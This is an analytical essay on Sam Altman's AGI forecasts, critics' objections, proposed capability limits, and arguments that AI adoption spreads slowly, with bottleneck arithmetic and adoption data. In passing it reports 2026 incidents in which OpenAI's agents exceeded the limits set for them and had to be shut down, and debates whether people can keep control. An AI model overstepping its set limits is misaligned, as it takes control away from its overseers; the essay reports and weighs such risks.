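Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this a month later when he called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in remarks to the Financial Times (reported in Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu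 Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). The two statements are compatible if Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely to mean any help that AI gives in building its successors. Such help can contribute to every new model without making progress faster than before.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried enough to call for a "speed limit". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei had earlier called for 60. He also put off the main training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and protect it from theft. These delays are a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but two weeks is very short compared with the years legislation can take.

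### Whether Altman misled regulators

Mowshowitz's remark about regulation raises a more serious accusation, that Altman's reassurance persuaded governments to hold back. Altman's testimony did change. Before the Senate in May 2023, he proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a European-style system requiring companies to get approval in advance, and Altman said that would be "disastrous".

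This shows that Altman had come to oppose a policy close to one he had once proposed. It doesn't show that he changed his position because of his forecast about AGI, or that any legislator relied on the forecast. The 2025 hearing was about competition with China, which gave both Altman and the senators a separate reason to oppose prior approval. Proving influence would take more direct evidence, such as an official who cited the promise of a quiet transition as a reason to delay a law, and Mowshowitz names no such official. He may be right about the essay's tone, but tone alone can't establish that Altman misled anyone.

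By September 2026, Altman was asking governments to do more. He told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

### The reply from iterative deployment

Altman answers the charge of complacency by arguing that releasing systems step by step is a way of preparing. He said in January 2025 that the long-term risks were real and hard to imagine precisely, and that the only way to deal with them was to "ship product and learn". On this view, a quiet arrival would be a success, because people would have encountered the technology while it was still weak.

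In *OpenAI #10*, Mowshowitz concedes much of this. He guessed that iterative deployment had so far been "net good for safety" compared with not doing it. He also saw drawbacks, because each release spurs competitors on and people stop noticing change that comes in small steps. His main objection is to the idea that developers can align superintelligent systems mostly by reacting to problems in present ones, since the worst problems may not show up until the systems are much more capable.

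Nate Soares had made the same objection directly to Altman. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI could go wrong. Altman had sent him a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* for comment before publishing it in February 2023. The draft said that releasing weaker systems would help "avoid" a situation in which humanity has one chance to get things right. Soares replied that such releases would not help with the situations he expected or smooth out the sudden changes he foresaw. In the published version, Altman wrote "minimize" instead of "avoid".

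Soares also argued that researchers could learn from existing systems by studying how they work inside, without releasing stronger ones. He thought safety researchers would have years of work to catch up on if companies stopped making AI more capable. In his final text, Altman added that safety had to progress faster relative to capability, but Soares felt that Altman had adjusted the wording without engaging with the main disagreements.

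Both sides can find support in the incidents of 2026, when OpenAI's agents several times exceeded the limits set for them. Critics can say that serious safety problems arrived before superintelligence, contrary to the impression Altman gave at DealBook. His remarks there did allow for some problems to come early, so the incidents don't refute him. Defenders can say that OpenAI found faults while it could still correct them. In September, after one incident, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". Learning from failures works only while people can stop a system that has gone wrong, and Soares and Mowshowitz doubt that people will keep that ability.

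### Altman's calls for limits in 2026

In late July 2026 Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The episode came out days after one of the agent incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*), but Altman still expected the outcome to be "hugely positive". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed that the singularity had come, because the agent had been pursuing a task that people gave it and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Altman later sounded less certain of the date, saying in an interview released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near and AI labs need*). "Singularity" has no agreed threshold and is at least as loosely defined as "AGI".

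Between the two remarks, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future.

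They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since the proposal's stated purpose was to start an agreement, but it restrains nobody until someone fills in those details. Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of danger, because two models that predict text equally well can differ in what they do when given tools and permission to act.

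In the December interview, Altman explained the worry behind the proposal, saying that his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He therefore wanted limits on "how fast and how far" it could go, which he thought more important than making sure that everybody could use new models before companies used them for automated research.

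Altman can be read as consistent. He said at DealBook that many of the safety concerns would come after AGI, and he now thinks that later stage is close. In 2023, he, Brockman and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already called for strict oversight of superintelligence but warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports.

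The other reading is that Altman has conceded the critics' main point. He used to rely on gradual release and people's ability to adapt, and hoped to pass through superintelligence "uneventfully". He now says that companies need common limits on their speed, and that these limits matter more than wide access to each new model. Stanciuc reports that Altman described this as a regretful conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist", which suggests that he has changed his mind.

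The first reading is right about where Altman sees the danger, and the second is right about how he thinks people should respond to it. His estimate of the time available has also shrunk. In December 2025 he suggested that AGI had already gone by and called superintelligence "a long way off". Less than a year later he said humanity was on the eve of the singularity. Neither statement is a measurement, but if both are roughly right, the gap between AGI and superintelligence looks more like the short timeline than the "long continuation" he described at DealBook.

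## The defence that change spreads slowly

The objections about danger mainly concern how fast AI improves. Altman's defenders focus instead on how fast people change what they do, which depends on habits, contracts, training and law as much as on the technology. Some of them work for Altman or openly agree with him. Others reached a similar view of the economy on their own and reject much else that he says.

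### Altman, Cowen and Achiam on inertia

Altman had cited society's inertia at DealBook, and he did so again in August 2026, when he told the podcaster David Senra that he had been wrong about the speed of change. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected "much more disruption" very soon, with the software business "up for grabs right away", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. Instead, he said, people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that he was grateful for this inertia, which he thought would make the transition "smoother and slower", but concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Senra compared the situation to that of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, which kept its customers for a while after Netflix began sending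 DVDs by post.

The admission fits the DealBook forecast, since the mistaken expectation dates from 2023 and by the end of 2024 Altman was already predicting a delay. It also shows that inertia is of little help in predicting when disruption will come. Altman cited inertia after the disruption failed to appear, and he does not say how long the delay will last.

The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar adjustment when he interviewed Altman in October 2025 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Cowen expected billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI in about two and a half years; he had earlier thought it would take one year. He said he was no gloomier about the technology, but "Maybe I'm more pessimistic about the humans." Altman agreed, and added that many patients would want a human doctor even if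 the AI doctor were better. Cowen also said that rents and house prices would be hard to bring down quickly with AI.

Altman gave an example of inertia from his own company, saying OpenAI was "very far" from having an AI system that could replace its internal messages, documents and email. He suspected that the models were capable enough, but that nobody had made the effort because "people get stuck in their own ways of doing things". If habit slows adoption even at OpenAI, hospitals and insurers are unlikely to move faster.

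Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, comes closest to repeating Altman's "whooshing" remark. According to the episode summary of *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he believes that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it, and that the biggest changes may come gradually. Achiam works for Altman, so his agreement adds little independent support. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors faster economic growth, is more detached. It is sympathetic to Altman's "gentle" thesis because important technologies usually take a while to raise productivity, but it calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and notes that broad economic data showed no sign of his short timeline.

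### Narayanan and Kapoor's separate argument

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor developed the fullest version of the argument, though they weren't setting out to defend Altman. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades and under human control.

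A month later, AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, and it changed world politics at once. The essay argued that AGI has no clear threshold and would have no immediate effect, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently. It said OpenAI's o3 model could reasonably be called AGI under some definitions, even though no company had yet released a useful agent for booking travel.

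This resembles Altman's proposal of December 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor in large part disagree with him. Altman treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, while they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and reject a fast takeoff. Altman calls the long-term changes "huge", but they think AGI's long-term effect on growth is uncertain because it depends on institutions as well as inventions. They write that if steam power alone could cause an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one.

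They also read OpenAI's charter differently. To them, whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work is a fact about the world that can't be tested in a laboratory. An AI can't do a medical researcher's job, for example, unless people allow it to run experiments on patients. On this reading, AGI could never whoosh by, because it would arrive only after the economy had already changed.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticizes the many AI chief executives who expect superintelligence to easily overcome such obstacles. Altman's remarks in August make him a partial exception. Other writers also see slow adoption but don't share his forecasts. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", and the newsletter Interconnects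 describes AI as in the first half decade of a 50-year process.

### From invention to reorganized work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan describes four stages a new technology has to pass through before it changes an economy, and what slows each one.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around popular ideas |
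| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability; the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

The last stage is usually the slowest, and the electrification of factories is the standard example. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners had to place machines near the shaft, even when that didn't suit the order of the work. Many of the first owners to switch to electricity replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shaft, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

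The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build on a single floor and stop one machine without stopping the others. This required new buildings, new layouts and retrained workers. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and did not pass half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had not yet raised productivity. A firm that gives every clerk a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that bought an electric motor but still drove all its machines from one shaft.

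The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. The IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. But Krugman warns against relying on one episode. The great productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technology, and the boom that computers eventually produced faded disappointingly early. The history is therefore better evidence for a delay than for the very large change that Altman expects after it.

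### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Even when a firm reorganizes well, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits its gains. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI can do 30 of those hours ten times faster. Those 30 hours shrink to 3 and the other 70 don't change, so the product takes 73 hours, and the same staff can make about 1.37 times as much (100/73). If AI did its part instantly, the product would still take 70 hours, and output would be only about 1.43 times the original.

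In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The share matters much more than the speed:

| Share of the work AI can do | Output if AI is ten times faster | Output if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 2.17 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.26 times | 10 times |
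| 99% | 9.17 times | 100 times |

The calculation overstates AI's effect in one respect, because it assumes that the firm can move its staff to the remaining work and sell all the extra output. If all firms are the same size and only a quarter of them manage this, a 37 percent increase in output at each of those firms raises total output by about 9 percent.

Drug development has the same limit. Kapoor and colleagues observe that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials would still take years. They add that the analysis should start with this bottleneck, since governments could make trials faster. The bottleneck depends partly on policy, so the 70 hours in the example could also fall.

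### Adoption, jobs and productivity so far

Figures for late 2026 show that AI use is widespread but shallow. Fortune reported in December that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey, though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. As for use outside work, TechSpot cites a survey in which 49 percent of US adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier.

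The gap between occasional and daily use supports the distinction between deployment and diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor drew in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so better product design can remove some barriers quickly.

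Researchers have estimated small productivity gains from generative AI. Narayanan's World Bank slides put its use at 0.5 to 3.5 percent of US work hours, enough to raise labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots might be expected to affect, and linked the answers to official records. Users saved about 3 percent of their time on average, and the economists found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

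Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, even after accounting for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The study can't rule out every other cause, but it suggests that averages can hide an early effect on people looking for a first job. Both studies predate the agents of late 2026, so they are better evidence about the first years of chatbots than about the present.

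On the whole the numbers fit Altman's prediction of a quiet start. They would also fit a world in which AGI had not arrived.

### AI workers and weak systems

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel turned that second possibility into an objection in *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025). He argued that AI systems that were really like human employees would spread very fast. They could read a company's files in minutes and share what they learned with every other copy. Hiring a person is risky because an employer can't be sure how good the person is, but a firm could copy an AI worker it already knew was good. Patel concluded that people who blame slow diffusion are excusing models that still lack the necessary abilities.

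If Patel is right, Altman's first two assertions are hard to reconcile. The early arrival of AGI would bring rapid change, and a quiet economy would be a sign that AGI had not come. The analogy with electrification would also weaken, because a good enough AI manager might redesign a factory, which a motor can't do. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not learn to do anything a person does, including managing other AIs. That would push the share of work AI can do in the bottleneck calculation toward 100 percent, where the limit disappears.

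Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still runs on equipment from the middle of the 20th century, despite its obvious drawbacks. Radiology is a useful test. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show projections that the profession will grow for decades, and he doubts that this is because radiologists still beat AI at some particular skill.

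But their own research gives some support to critics like Marcus who blame unreliable systems. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper they co-wrote that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. The Census figures don't show which explanation is right, since software firms may lead because AI is best at programming or because they have the least to reorganize. Both are probably true. Patel's argument is strongest for jobs done entirely on a computer, where a firm could add an AI worker without altering its buildings or waiting for a change in the law.

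Slow adoption now is also weak evidence of how fast AI will spread later. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, concedes part of the point. He told a machine learning conference in July that the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, though he doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

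### Effects that need no wide adoption

Some effects of AI don't have to pass through the four stages. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This didn't require any other firm to adopt anything. Yet the proof does not by itself change how engineers design aircraft or pipes. Discovery can happen much faster than adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor never denied.

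Cryptography is a harder case for them. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Even so, both companies moved up their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

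Here slow diffusion makes the danger worse, because the inertia Altman was grateful for in August also slows repairs. An attacker needs one working method, but the remedy has to reach banks, browsers, phones and government networks, many of them old and hard to update. Ordinary software flaws raise the same problem. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman discussed critical vulnerabilities that AI models had found in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The summary of Achiam's interview also mentions AI finding flaws faster than people can patch them.

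So far the cryptographic findings are evidence only of what could happen, because the two companies that found the weaknesses chose to warn the government. Narayanan and Kapoor can also reply that capability differs from power, and that people decide what access a system gets. But they hold that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, and that this gives society many chances to step in. The models in this case were still unreleased, and the main safeguard was the judgment of the two companies that had them.

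Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion, and their safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment. They say a reader can consistently accept one argument and doubt the other. Evidence about offices and factories is therefore much more relevant to Altman's economic forecast than to whether the danger comes later.
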